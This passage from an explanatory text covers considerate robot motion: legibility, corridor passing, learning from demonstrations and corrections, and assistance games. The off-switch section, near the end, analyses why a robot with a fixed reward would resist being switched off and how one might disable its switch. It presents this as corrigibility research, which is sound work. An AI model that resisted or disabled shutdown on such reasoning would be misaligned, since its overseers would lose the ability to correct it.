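The costs so far deal with where the robot is, but people also need to know what it is about to do. Suppose two mugs are on the counter, and the cook wants whichever one the robot isn't taking. The sooner he can tell which mug the gripper is moving toward, the sooner he can reach for the other.

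Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties of motion, predictability and legibility, in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that observers expect the robot to move efficiently, keeping some cost $C$ low, so they define the predictability of a trajectory $\xi$ as $e^{-C[\xi]}$.

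For legibility, the observer reasons backwards from the motion to the goal. If the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G),$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$ and $P(G)$ is the probability of $G$ before the robot moves. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the motion so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less likely the further out of its way the robot has gone.

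In this example, the mugs stand 0.4 metres apart, and the gripper starts 1 metre in front of the point midway between them. $C$ is the path length in metres times 10, and the cook initially thinks both mugs equally likely. The cost so far and the starting costs are the same for both mugs, so they cancel, and only the remaining distances matter.

Halfway through a direct reach for the right-hand mug, the gripper is 51.0 centimetres from it and 58.3 centimetres from the other. The remaining costs are 5.10 and 5.83, so the probability of the right-hand mug is $1/(1+e^{-0.73})$, or 0.68. If the path instead bows outwards, putting the gripper 25 centimetres to the right of the centre line at halfway, the remaining costs are 5.02 and 6.73 and the probability is 0.85.

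A legible trajectory needs a high probability early on. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole motion, with more weight on the beginning:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt},$$

where $f(t)$ could be $T-t$ for a motion that lasts $T$ seconds. For the two reaches, with the bowed one made of two straight segments and the gripper moving forward at a steady speed, this gives:

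| | Direct reach | Bowed reach |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right mug a quarter of the way | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Halfway | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| **Legibility score** | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The bowed reach is only about 4 centimetres longer, but its predictability score is a third lower. So more legible motion can be less predictable, and an engineer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

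Without a limit, the optimiser can exaggerate the motion too much. In this example, swinging the gripper further to the right always raises the calculated probability, even if the gripper ends up over the sink. Real observers stop reasoning the way the calculation assumes and may conclude that the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore require $C[\xi]\le\beta$, where $\beta$ is now a limit on cost. In their user studies, people understood the motion better as it became more exaggerated within the limit, but beyond it they grew less confident about the robot's intent.

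Legible motion has a modest benefit. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and divided them between tests of legibility and predictability. The videos showed a dot, a person or a two-armed robot called HERB reaching for one of two objects. In the legibility test, people stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

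In the predictability test, people found the direct reach closer to what they expected from the dot and the person, but not from HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each imagined a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. These observers did not share a single cost $C$, which the formula requires.

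Legibility can also conflict with other kinds of consideration. Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser moved the path much closer to a nearby obstacle than people would expect, to make the goal clearer. If that obstacle were the cook's elbow, the robot would need a separate constraint to keep clear of it.

### Staying out of the way at close quarters

Besides moving legibly to help the cook plan around it, the arm can plan its own motion around him. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) found that people who shared a task with a robot arm finished sooner and felt safer and more comfortable when the arm's planner took account of them.

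A detour made out of consideration for a person lengthens the robot's path, but at close quarters it can save time overall if the two get in each other's way less often. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, likewise found that predictable and legible motion improved both performance and people's trust or comfort in a physical task with a robot.

### What should a robot signal in a corridor?

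Many researchers who applied legibility to driving robots kept the idea that the robot should make its destination clear. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested whether this helps someone who has to get past the robot. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot drove the other way at up to 0.33 metres a second. Each participant met five versions of the robot, in varying order, and made six trips with each.

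All five used model predictive control and predicted that people would keep a constant velocity. They differed in what the robot's motion signalled:

- **Destination:** the robot favoured motion that made clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** it steered early towards the left or right, having chosen the side at random beforehand.
- **Adaptive side:** it predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
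- **Social momentum:** it calculated the angular momentum of the robot and the person around each other, whose sign shows on which side they are starting to pass, and reinforced that side.
- **No signal:** it only made progress and avoided collisions.

The researchers calculated how long before the closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated the robot's share in avoiding a collision.

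| Version | Clear passing course before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People sped up and slowed down most around the robot that signalled its destination, and significantly more than around any of the three that signalled a side. They also found it more mentally and physically demanding than the two adaptive versions. One participant complained of being "about to bump into the robot each time". However, people did not rate the destination-signalling robot significantly worse than the one with no signal, so signalling a destination was mostly useless rather than harmful.

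This follows from the mathematics. In the mug example, the direct path leaves the goal ambiguous, so the robot has to exaggerate its motion. In a corridor, a direct path to one end is very unlikely to be mistaken for a path to the other. The most legible path is therefore also the most predictable, straight down the middle, where the oncoming person wants to walk. That person already knows where the robot is going but needs to know which side it will pass on.

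Goyal and colleagues thus correct the earlier view's choice of goals but keep its inference. The two versions that steer towards a chosen side use the same kind of formula, with points to the left and right of the hallway's end as the possible goals. They also correct the assumption that the robot's intention stays fixed. A robot reaching for a mug can commit to it from the start, but a robot in a hallway may need to switch if the person has already chosen the same side.

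It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from clearer signals. The adaptive versions also gave way more, and people may have liked having more room. The fixed-side version helps separate the two effects, since it ignored which side people preferred and often broke the usual convention. Compared with the version with no signal, it still produced a clear passing course much earlier, and people moved more smoothly around it, but they rated it no more competent. Signalling therefore seems to help people move, while adapting to them makes the robot seem more capable. Participants did not rate the five versions significantly differently on how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was headed, so the evidence that they could tell comes from their movements.

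A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed between the versions, but they still moved more smoothly around the social-momentum robot than around the one with no signal. This suggests the approach could help a cook who is watching a pan, although he would have to see the robot at least out of the corner of his eye. The participants were mostly young, and they met one slow robot at a time.

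### Proofs and terms that engineers can inspect

A hand-written model lets engineers prove some things about a robot before it meets anyone. Jafari and colleagues prove that their social-force robot is stable, meaning that its speed and rate of turn cannot grow without limit. The proof keeps an account of energy, because the robot's kinetic energy can rise only by as much as the virtual forces supply. The most that one wall can supply is its push added up over every distance $y$:

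$$\int_0^\infty \alpha_b e^{-y/\beta_b}\,dy=\alpha_b\beta_b = 300\text{ N}\times0.5\text{ m}=150\text{ J}.$$

They prove a similar limit for the pull towards the goal. They assume that each person supplies only a finite amount of energy, because a person could in principle keep adding energy by chasing the robot. Adding all the limits together gives a maximum energy and therefore a maximum speed.

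The result rules out a robot that reacts more and more violently as people react to it, but the robot could still collide with someone. The limit is also loose, since 150 joules from one wall could bring the robot from rest to about 3.5 metres a second. Jafari and colleagues note that standard learned policies lack even this kind of proof, because a neural network has no simple formula to analyse, although engineers can add other mechanisms that provide guarantees.

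Separate terms also let engineers change one term and observe the effect. Jafari and colleagues built a second version of the robot in which the push from a person depends on the time to collision, $T$, instead of distance. They calculate $T$ by dividing the distance between the robot and the person by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. The push in newtons is $e^{(2.5-T)/0.3}$, with $T$ in seconds, so it is about 5 newtons when the person is two seconds away and about 148 when the person is one second away.

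Thirty-two people each walked towards the robot five times per version in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. Neither version hit anyone. The robot's closest approach averaged 0.99 metres when it used time to collision and 0.73 metres when it used distance, and the median comfort ratings were 4 and 3 out of 5, respectively. The time-to-collision version also moved more slowly near people, which may explain some of the extra comfort. The researchers had tuned both versions in simulation, where the difference between them was much smaller.

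### Norms that nobody wrote down

A planner accounts only for the kinds of consideration that its engineers thought of. If they wrote no penalty for driving between two people who are talking or across a freshly mopped floor, the robot will do either whenever that is the shortest way. Engineers can add a term for each case after someone complains, but every new term needs a weight, which can upset the balance among the existing terms.

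The right weights also change with the situation, as Francis and colleagues acknowledge. Sisbot and colleagues suggest adding states such as asleep and awake, and a household would also need values for a child, a guest who is afraid of the robot, and a cook in a hurry. The armchair trial shows that even researchers who study the question can guess wrong about something as simple as which side a robot should approach from.

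Some qualities are difficult to write down. Jafari and colleagues also had trained operators steer their robot by remote control at a fixed speed, while telling participants that it was driving itself. At 1.4 metres a second, participants found the remote-controlled robot more comfortable than the one that used time to collision, even though it kept about the same distance and left less time to collision. They also rated its movement as smoother, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 4. Jafari and colleagues think this smoothness explains the extra comfort, but they don't know which features of the motion people were responding to, so they cannot yet write a cost term for it.

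## Learning consideration from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

When engineers cannot write a cost term for something people like, a robot may still be able to learn it from data. The data may come from practice in a simulated crowd, recordings of people steering robots, people's choices between pairs of paths, or a person pushing on the robot's arm. Engineers still specify some of the considerate behavior themselves, and how much depends on the source of the data.

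### Practising in a simulated crowd

Chen and Liu's team trained a robot to cross a crowd by reinforcement learning, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. At each step the robot received the reward in the first row that applied:

| Event during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hit someone | −0.25 |
| Its smallest gap to anyone, $d$ metres, was under 0.2 | $-(0.2-d)/2$ |
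| It reached its goal | 1 |
| None of these | 0 |

The robot began by imitating 3,000 trips made by ORCA, a hand-written method in which each agent assumes that the others will do their share to avoid collisions. It then practised for another 10,000 trips. Its neural network learned how much weight to give each person. In one scene, it gave the most weight to someone who was about to come close rather than to the nearest person.

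Nobody wrote a rule for that, but the designers wrote the rule about distance. The penalty stops at 20 centimetres, as in JESSI's reward, and there is no term for startling someone from behind.

The reward also trades comfort against time, because later rewards count for less. At a preferred speed of one metre a second, each second of delay multiplies the value of arriving by 0.9. On a ten-second trip, arriving a second sooner raises the total reward, as valued at the start, by about 0.039 points. Spending one step 10 centimetres from someone halfway through the trip lowers it by about 0.030. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore pass that close to a person for one step if doing so saves a second.

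In 500 simulated trials among people who reacted to the robot, the best version of the learned policy had a success rate of 100%, to the nearest percentage point. It took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 for a hand-written planner using ORCA. But it spent 3% of its time within 20 centimetres of someone, which its designers used as their measure of discomfort. The ORCA planner, to which they had added a 10-centimetre margin, spent none, so it was more considerate by that measure.

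ORCA also controlled the simulated people, so they gave way reliably. When the researchers made the robot invisible to them, the ORCA planner's success rate fell from 99% to 43%, because it still relied on others to do their share of the avoiding. A policy trained only among people who give way could learn to rely on them too. Chen and colleagues report results for each setting separately, so they don't show how a policy trained in one would perform in the other. In a kitchen, a policy with this fault would have near misses with a cook who has his back turned, even though it had scored well in simulation. Developers can test for the fault beforehand by making some of the simulated people ignore the robot, as the participants in Michigan often did in Stratton and colleagues' experiment.

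### Copying what people do

Imitation learning doesn't require a hand-written reward function. In *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024) criticize predefined features and reward functions for building in assumptions about how people behave. Their system, which was still in development, learns from demonstrations using raw sensor data. It also accounts for the future paths of nearby pedestrians, because polite navigation depends on when the robot moves as well as where.

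Suppose an operator drives the robot up to the kitchen door, waits for the cook to come out, and then drives it in. If the training data keep the positions but not the times, the policy learns the route through the door without the wait. The robot could then follow the recorded path closely and still meet the cook in the doorway. A score based on the shape of the path would miss this error, but engineers would find it by comparing when the robot and the person each reach the point where their paths cross.

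Demonstrators may also behave differently when a robot is present. Recordings of people walking among other people show how they treat each other, but people may not treat a robot the same way. A policy trained on such recordings could predict the recorded behavior well and still fail once the robot moves among people. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) cites experiments in which people's feedback depended on the robot's current behavior. If the same is true of demonstrations, developers would need to collect new ones as the robot improves.

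Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward or cost from demonstrations instead of copying the actions. It looks for the reward or cost weights that would make the demonstrations sensible choices, often using the same noisily rational model used to predict where people will walk. Once the robot has the weights, it can plan in a room where nobody has demonstrated anything.

The method depends on the engineer's formula for each feature, the quantity that a weight applies to. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup and tried to keep the cup close to a table. The formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration dropped the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually,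 which looks more natural. The software could not clearly infer a person's preference from a single demonstration, but it inferred the right preference from all 12 together.

### Choosing between two paths

Many people cannot steer a robot well but can easily say which of two paths they prefer. Suppose the robot shows the cook two routes. Route A takes 2 seconds longer than route B and passes 0.5 metres farther from him. The robot loses 1 point per second, and the engineer considers two hypotheses about the cook, that an extra metre of distance is worth either 2 points or 8 points to him. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the routes' total rewards, the noisily rational model with $\beta$ set to 1 gives

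$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

| | 2 points per metre | 8 points per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A, $R_A-R_B$ | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Chance that he chooses A | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the hypothesis beforehand | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Probability after he chooses A** | **0.23** | **0.77** |

The last row again comes from Bayes' rule, which gives 0.88 divided by the sum of 0.88 and 0.27, or about 0.77. The probability of the higher value would rise to 0.91 if he chose A again in the same comparison, and fall to 0.35 if he chose B instead.

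Some comparisons are much less informative. If route A passed 2 metres farther away instead of half a metre, both hypotheses would predict that he would choose it, so his choice would raise the probability of the higher value only to 0.53. Researchers therefore look for more informative comparisons. *CRED* (2026) presents a method that designs the environments used in them. In its user study, the rewards it learned for navigation had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. Participants also reported less mental effort. However, the participants' instructions defined the true reward, so the study tested how well the method recovers an assigned preference, and people's own preferences may be less consistent.

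The robot's model of how people choose can also be wrong. Someone may reject a route because of a small chance of being hit, even if its average outcome is better. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested the effect of using the wrong model in simulation with two artificial teachers, one that judged routes by their average outcome and one that weighted probabilities and outcomes unevenly, as people often do. The learner made better choices when its model matched the teacher's way of choosing. Because the teachers were artificial, the experiment doesn't show which model fits a real cook.

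### A push on the arm

People near a robot may also correct it by hand. Most arms built for contact use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and damper tied it to its planned path. If the woman pushes the arm away from her face, it yields, but it returns to the same path once she lets go. She therefore has to keep pushing until the mug is on the table.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong. Their robot responds in four steps:

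1. It measures the force of the push.
2. It bends the rest of its planned trajectory, $\xi_R$, in the direction of the push, to estimate the trajectory the person wants, $\xi_H$.
3. It compares the features of the two trajectories and updates its weights.
4. It plans the rest of the task with the new weights.

The update rule is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

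where $\hat\theta$ is the robot's current estimate of the weights, $\Phi$ lists the features of a trajectory and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the only feature is the arm's average distance from the woman. The plan keeps 0.4 metres away, and her push bends it to 0.6 metres. If $\alpha$ is 5, the reward for distance rises by 1 point per metre. The arm then stays farther from her for the rest of the errand without another push.

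Ten people tried this on a robot arm carrying a cup, pushing the arm to keep the cup upright, carry it lower over the table, or keep it away from a laptop. With learning, they used less force and spent less time pushing than with impedance control alone, and the arm did the tasks better. Participants rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7 with learning and 1.7 without, but they did not find the robot easier to anticipate with learning. One participant said the arm seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push.

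This is good evidence that learning from a push works better than ignoring it, at least under favourable conditions. The participants all had technical backgrounds, the researchers showed them the trajectory to aim for, and the robot already had the relevant feature. Bajcsy and colleagues add that preferences about timing would need a different approach. Their robot could learn to carry the mug lower, for example, but not to wait until the woman had put down her spoon.

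People also push imprecisely. Someone who presses the gripper down may also tilt the mug, and the robot would then learn that the person wants the mug tilted. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot updates only the feature that the person was most likely trying to change. This reduces unintended learning, but someone who wants to change two things with one push has to push again.

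### When the robot lacks the right feature

Choosing the most likely feature does not help if the one that matters is missing. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the cup while keeping it away from their bodies, to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. The robot's cost had terms for the distance from the table and from a laptop, but none for the distance from a person. Some demonstrations happened to keep clear of the laptop too, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop.

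If someone then moved the laptop, the robot could carry coffee close to the person, even though that person had taught it not to. The fault might go unnoticed until the layout changed, so engineers need to test the learned cost function with the people and objects rearranged.

The same thing can happen when a person physically corrects the robot. In another example, the robot could adjust only the cup's distance from the table. When a person twisted the cup upright, the robot interpreted this as a correction to its height, and its path began to oscillate. An engineer would see people repeatedly undoing the effects of their own corrections.

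Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate whether any of its features can explain a push. It calculates the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, $u$. Its confidence is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of values that describe a push and $\lambda$ is the penalty for human effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so $u$ and $u^*$ are similar and confidence is high. A mostly sideways push lowers the cup only incidentally, so confidence is low and the robot barely changes its weights. Fisac and colleagues' robot uses $\beta$ in much the same way when it stops trusting its forecast of where someone is walking.

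In a study with 12 participants, this method learned significantly better than the simpler update when the relevant feature was missing, and about equally well when it was present. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning. The method helps the robot avoid learning the wrong lesson, but does not teach it to keep the cup upright. The robot can also still learn the wrong lesson when a known feature happens to fit the push, as the laptop did. Bobu and colleagues expect this to become more common as robots consider more features, because more of them will fit any one push by chance. Varied demonstrations help because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

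### Whose feedback, and when

A robot can also learn from simple ratings, but the ratings depend on who gives them and when. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) examined both factors in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20 studies, all of which had real participants and measured both the robot and the people. Many studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger studies did not represent the intended users. Only one of the 20 studies measured perceived safety.

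If most of the people rating a robot's behavior are healthy young engineers, the robot may learn to keep distances that suit them but frighten an elderly woman with poor balance. An average score would hide this problem if the test group resembled the training group. To detect it, developers would have to report results separately for different kinds of people, including some whose feedback they did not use in training.

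Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort objects in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and collected crates. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could do so whenever they liked, while the other group received a prompt after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

| | When they liked | When prompted |
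|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 78% | 93% |

The prompted group gave more ratings without a measurable increase in mental load. But unprompted ratings more closely matched how safe people later said they had felt. A person who dislikes how closely the robot passes may press the button straight away, whereas a prompt a minute later may come when they feel fine.

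The result has several limitations. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot always stopped a metre from others to avoid collisions, so participants could reasonably call the distance sufficient even if they disliked it. The researchers recruited people from their own institute. They also did not train the robot on the ratings, so they could not test whether better-timed feedback produces better behaviour. Finally, they left out four more people who gave no feedback, although a home robot would have to be considerate to people like them too.

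### Learning on top of hand-written rules

Several recent systems combine learning with hand-written consideration. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, start from a formula for discomfort that psychologists had fitted to experiments on how people walk around each other. In simplified form, the discomfort between the robot and a person at distance $d$ is

$$F=\frac{I_{\text{robot}}\,I_{\text{person}}}{d^2}.$$

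Each $I$ depends on the body's size and orientation. With the published values, a robot causes roughly one and a half times as much discomfort in front of a person as it does at the same distance behind them. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that balances discomfort against the energy a detour uses.

Thirty students and staff in virtual-reality headsets stood in scenes while a virtual agent walked past. They rated its paths 4.21 out of 5 for comfort, 1.12 points above the better of two rule-based methods, one of which was ORCA. This large difference may be due to the discomfort formula rather than to learning. Everyone in the scenes stood still, so a classical planner could have searched a map of discomfort computed with the same formula. The researchers tested neither such a planner nor a purely learned policy.

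The formula also conflicts with an older hand-written rule. RLSLM's agent passed in front of people in only 5 of 42 test scenes, compared with 23 when the researchers removed the effect of facing direction. Sisbot and colleagues' planner uses a visibility criterion that penalizes places behind a person most heavily, because a robot there may startle them. The virtual-reality study could hardly have detected that problem, because participants identified the agent's start and destination before it moved and could hear its footsteps. A cook beside a noisy extractor fan would not know where the robot was going or hear it coming.

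*Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses learning to adjust the settings of a classical planner. The system, LE-Nav, uses a vision-language model to rate how crowded and difficult the scene is. A smaller network turns the ratings into nine settings, including speed limits and cost weights. The network learned to do this from recordings of experts who retuned the planner by hand in different places. The planner still computes the motion, and engineers can read every setting.

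The researchers tested LE-Nav on a robotic wheelchair in five situations, with three runs for each method. In a dense crowd, one of the two planners they used, called TEB, gave these results:

| Settings | Runs completed | Average time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by experts for speed | 2 of 3 | 30.9 s | 0.575 |
| Fixed by experts for caution | 3 of 3 | 53.2 s | 0.800 |
| Adjusted by LE-Nav | 3 of 3 | 45.7 s | 0.824 |

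The researchers' own score combines success, speed, safety and smoothness. A version of LE-Nav scored highest in four of the five situations, but its lead over the best fixed settings was never more than about 0.025. With so few runs, such small leads could be due to chance. LE-Nav with TEB had a clearer advantage in that it completed all 15 runs and was faster than the cautious settings in every situation, while the fast settings failed every run in two situations.

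Ten groups of wheelchair users and pedestrians also rated LE-Nav above a planner that reinforcement learning had tuned in simulation. They therefore favoured learning from experts over learning in a simulator. They did not try the fixed settings, so their ratings do not show that people prefer either learned planner to one tuned by hand.

None of these studies compared a good hand-written planner, a purely learned policy and a hybrid of the two on the same robot among people who could move freely, but the evidence so far favours hybrids for moving through shared spaces. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) found that a classical planner's paths already matched human demonstrations in many of the situations in SCAND, a large set of recordings of social navigation. It argues against discarding such planners. Learning is more useful for situations where the planner's paths differ from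 the demonstrations, and for recognising which situation the robot is in.

The case for learning is stronger for one person's preferences. An engineer cannot know in advance how high a particular person likes their mug carried, and in Bajcsy and colleagues' study a few pushes were enough to teach the robot a similar preference. However, an engineer had still chosen the features. A home robot should therefore record the pushes that its features cannot account for, because developers can use them to find which features are missing.

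## Leaving the robot uncertain about what people want

Robots that learn from pushes or comparisons usually form one best estimate of what a person wants and act as if it were correct. Suppose a robot has inferred from a few breakfasts that a woman takes milk in her tea. A planner that maximises a fixed reward gains nothing by asking her, so the robot pours the milk even on the day she wants lemon. Russell's three principles suggest instead that the robot should maximise a reward that only she knows, and so must keep learning what it is.

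### One reward, known only to the person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game with two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now also call it an assistance game. At each step $t$, both players see the state $s_t$, and the person chooses an action $a^H_t$ and the robot an action $a^R_t$. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have. The solution is the pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the person and $\pi^R$ for the robot, that maximises

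$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right].$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts as if no robot were there, which can be a poor way to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to the person and a staple 0.48, a person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 points on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. In an assistance game, the person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn or ask, although nobody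 has written a reward for these behaviors.

A robot that ignores teaching can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that takes turns placing blocks with a person and has to infer which of two shapes the person wants. At one stage, the right shape needs a block at the side next, while the wrong shape needs blocks at the side and on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the right shape a probability of 0.30, and the person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wrong shape would also start at the side half the time, so Bayes' rule raises the probability only to $0.30/(0.30+0.35)$, or 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape by putting the next block on top. If the person had started with the top block, the robot would have completed the same shape by adding the side block. A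 robot that assumes the person may be signalling can draw a stronger conclusion from the same move.

### Why a robot would let someone switch it off

A robot with a fixed reward has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses whether uncertainty about the reward changes this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

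Suppose the action is pouring milk into the woman's tea. The robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that she wants milk, in which case pouring it is worth 10 points, and 0.4 that she doesn't, in which case pouring it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the milk when she wants it and stops the robot when she doesn't, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$ points on average.

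But she may be on the phone and nod without looking. If she makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\times10\,(1-e)-0.4\times10\,e=6-10e.$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when $e$ is 0.4. More generally, if the robot assigns a probability $p$ of at least 0.5 to her wanting the milk, waiting is better whenever $e$ is below $1-p$. The robot should therefore defer to her if she is wrong less often than its own best guess would be.

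| Robot's probability that she wants milk | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her to decide whether to switch it off, and does better to ignore her if she ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

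The person's choice also has to carry information. If the woman pressed the switch at random, $e$ would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1 point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

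In the game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that switching off is harmless. According to *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, a humanoid may be unable to return safely even to a neutral standing posture if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. If stopping lost 10 points, as pouring unwanted milk does, the switch would prevent no loss, so waiting would be worth no more than acting. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens have built a monitor, PRISM, that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

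### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers also tell a robot what they want by writing a reward, and they leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the one the engineer intended. They assume that an engineer tends to write rewards that work well in the places they have in mind. If the intended weights are $w^*$, the probability of writing the weights $\tilde w$ is

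$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto e^{\beta V(\tilde w,\,w^*)},$$

where $V$ is the average reward, scored with the intended weights, that a robot following the written ones would earn in those places. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable engineer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written weights to the intended ones.

Suppose an engineer tests the robot only in dry kitchens and writes a cost of 1 point per metre travelled. In someone's home, the robot comes to a freshly mopped floor. The short route is 4 metres long, including 1 metre of wet floor, and the dry route is 6 metres. Taken literally, the written reward favours the short route. But neither a penalty nor a bonus for wet floors would have made any difference in the dry kitchens, so the written reward is no evidence about either. The robot might give equal probability to three possibilities:

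| Intended treatment of wet floor | Cost of the short route | Cost of the dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 points a metre | 24 | 6 |
| No effect | 4 | 6 |
| Bonus of 20 points a metre | −16 | 6 |
| **Average** | 4 | 6 |
| **Worst case** | 24 | 6 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would still cross the wet floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, so it goes round it.

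They tested the method in a simulated grid world where the reward's designer had planned for grass and dirt but forgotten lava. Their robot had no lava detector, but it still entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot, and the sorting made it harder for the other robot to work out which rewards the designer might have intended.

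Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar but useful things, such as a rubber mat the family put down to give its wheels more grip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

### When the robot's model is wrong

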